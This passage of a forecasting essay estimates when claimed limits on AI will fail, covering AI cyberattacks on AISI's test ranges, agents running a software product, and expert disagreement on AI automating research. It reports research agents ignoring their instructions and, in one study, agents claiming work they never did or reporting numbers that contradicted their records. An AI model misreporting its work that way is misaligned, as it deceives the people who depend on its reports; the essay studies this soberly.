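The trend points strongly the other way. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a range that AISI had spent five months building. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the medians were 15.4 hours and $168. A multiplier of 2 is more cautious than the 3 this trend might seem to justify, because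 the security team in the rewritten claim can use the same generation of models.

The result is about 50%, but it depends heavily on the starting point and the adjustment for the trend. Someone who started at 26% and ignored the trend would get 27%, while someone who started at 45% and tripled the odds for the trend would get 72%. All three estimates are reasonable, and none of them supports saying that AI can't do the task or that it is bound to do it next year.

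A success also has to become public before anyone can count it. If there is a 70% chance that somebody runs and publishes a suitable test in time, the chance that the claim is recorded as having failed drops from 53% to 37%. The 70% seems a fair guess because AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests. The lower figure is the right one for a forecaster making a bet, but the higher one is right for a network's owner because an intruder does not have to publish anything.

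### A software product run by agents

The claim about software is that AI cannot run a large product for a year without human direction. A version with a date might be that by 5 December 2029, no AI system will have run a product with at least 50,000 paying customers for twelve months in a row. The system would have to choose the product's features, fix its faults and answer its users, and the product would have to lose customers no faster than in the year before. People could do only what the law requires a person to do.

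The phrase "without human direction" needs a careful definition. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. Anyone setting odds has to decide in advance whether this kind of help counts as direction, because the question is likely to come up many times over a year. The paper recommends documenting every human intervention, releasing the logs and reporting the costs.

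The deadline is three years away because a trial has to last a year. The claim can fail by December 2027 only if someone has already begun a trial. For it to fail by December 2029, a trial must start by December 2028, so AI must acquire the ability within 24 months.

There is little to go on for a starting figure. Only three of the programming claims in the table can be scored: two fell, after 3 and 24 months, and Brooks's held for all of its 120. The median is 24 months. Allowing for standing claims that nobody recorded, 36 seems reasonable, and 1 − 2^(−24/36) is 37%. These numbers are illustrations too:

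| Step | Multiply the odds by | Chance of failing by December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetimes of similar claims | – | 37% |
| Elicitation and budget | 0.7 | 29% |
| Cheap checking | 0.5 | 17% |
| Trend | 1.5 | 24% |

The best evidence on elicitation comes from research projects, which demand some of the same abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

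The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had to consult other AI systems as reviewers, and when these found faults in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing work. They also ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

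Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably would not have helped these agents. That is why the multiplier is below 1. Repeating one project with a different model and different agent software produced nearly all of the same failures. But the study is small, newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, and running a product is a different job from writing a paper, so 0.7 is about as low as the evidence allows.

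As with Redis, no program can test which features a product should have. Sales and complaints show whether a decision was right only months later, and they also reflect everything else that happened in between. This is why the multiplier is 0.5.

The trend in time horizons would suggest a figure higher than 24%. METR measured a horizon of one work week in November. A working year is about 50 times as long, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model would reach it in about 20 months, before the trial has to start. But that projection is for one person's year of work on tasks a computer can grade, at a 50% success rate. A large product takes a team, and Naam reported far shorter horizons than METR's for ordinary work at OpenAI and Google. Because of these limits, a multiplier of 1.5 gives the trend only partial weight.

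Some company would also have to hand a profitable product to an AI system and not intervene for a year. If there is a 50% chance that any company does so in time, the chance of a recorded failure is about 12%.

### The dispute over open-ended work

Well-informed people disagree most about how much it matters that a task's results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. From the nineteen claims, they would probably infer that limits on checkable work fall quickly, that limits on judgement persist, and that routine use comes well after the first success.

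*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine leading agents write 15 research papers each. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions for a good result. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. In 114, the agent failed an integrity check, most often because it had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

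The weak point in this position is the claim that the gap is growing. Two rejected papers and 135 failures show a gap at one time, and showing that it is widening would take repeated measurements. Kapoor also co-wrote the study that included the two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written them. Even a widening gap would not mean slow progress. If ability at checkable tasks doubles every four months and ability at open-ended tasks doubles every eight, the ratio between them doubles every eight months, yet ability at open-ended tasks still grows eightfold in two years. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which should eventually show how fast AI is improving at open-ended work.

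The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, now expects superintelligence sooner than he did. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

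Patel accepts that AI has advanced mostly in the parts of mathematics where results are easy to verify, and says AI research resembles those parts. Researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without needing a beautiful theory of why it works. A method that helps on one measure also tends to help elsewhere. Researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at much else. If he is right, claims about judgement would be proved wrong soon after those about easily checked work, because AI systems doing AI research would build better models for everything. A forecaster who agreed would hesitate to use how long past claims held up to estimate how long a new one will.

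This argument is weakest where it moves from checkable measures to research as a whole. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic who objects that choosing a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also grants that current systems are worse than people at almost everything.

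A good measure may not be enough, however. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The improvement was measurable, and the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. OpenAI's figures for its own work are also mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), although a computer can measure the speed and output of that code too.

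Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will speed up AI research enough to fit years of progress into months with a fixed supply of computing. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Under the constant-rate formula, a median of 2040 implies roughly a 14% chance within three years, so Erdil's two estimates are consistent, although they describe slightly different events.

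Erdil would probably read the record as fast progress on separate tasks, with no evidence that this progress speeds up further progress. A list of claims that proved wrong cannot provide that evidence. But a feedback loop might leave little public evidence until it was well under way, so the lack of evidence in the record is only a weak reason to doubt that one exists. Full automation also covers much more than security and programming. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store in 2027, and both claims in the worked examples could fail years before 2040 without contradicting the forecast.

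For the product claim, the dispute is over one or two multipliers. Someone persuaded by Kapoor and colleagues might use 0.25 instead of 0.5 for ease of checking, which lowers the result from 24% to 13%. Someone persuaded by Patel might use 6 instead of 1.5 for the trend, which raises it from 24% to 55%. These figures are illustrations, and none of the people named has given such a figure. The dispute matters less for the network claim, because much of an attack can be checked and the deadline is only a year away.

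### Planning for the claim to fail

People who rely on a claimed limit on AI can often make a good decision without knowing the exact odds that it will fail. Suppose a company could spend £100,000 on extra protection that would prevent a £2 million loss. The protection is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the claim about defended networks has a 53% chance of failing within a year, and attackers would then reach this company one time in five, the chance of the loss is about 11%. Even with the lowest estimate, 27%, it is 5.4%, so the company should buy the protection. More precise odds would be useful only if the range of estimates put the chance of loss below 5% at one end and above it at the other.

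Preparation takes time, so the odds that matter are those of the claim failing before preparation is finished. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its oldest systems. If the claim it depends on has an even chance of failing within a year, the constant-rate formula gives a 65% chance of failure within 18 months. A hospital that starts now has about one chance in three of finishing first. If it waits until somebody announces that the claim has failed, it is certain to be exposed for the full 18 months. The same applies to an AI developer or regulator who allows a release because the model is incapable of serious harm. Safeguards need to be ready before AI gains that ability, and the claim should lapse when a new model arrives, even if that model is still untested.

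Public test results may come too late to serve as a warning. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Constantin. AISI published its results on 1 December. A company that waited for a model to beat the hardest official test before reviewing its defences would have started about two weeks after the release. Partial results, such as the average number of steps completed in an attack, give earlier warning.

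Some measures are worth taking whether or not a claimed limit on AI holds. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. These measures also help against human attackers, so little of the money is wasted if AI improves more slowly than expected.

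AISI's estimates of how fast AI is improving at security tasks are a good official example of a judgement that others can review, because each has a date, a success rate and a computing budget. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. In May, it reported that two new models had exceeded even that trend, and that it could not tell whether this was the start of a new trend. It also listed what the evidence could not show, including when AI would reach any particular ability and how it would perform against defended systems, and promised to update its estimates.

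The May post gave no date for the next update, though. The February figure, an internal estimate, was already out of date when AISI published it in May, because the new models had exceeded it. A system owner who uses such an estimate can set a date for updating it, such as 5 March 2027, or the day AISI publishes its first result against active defences if that comes sooner.
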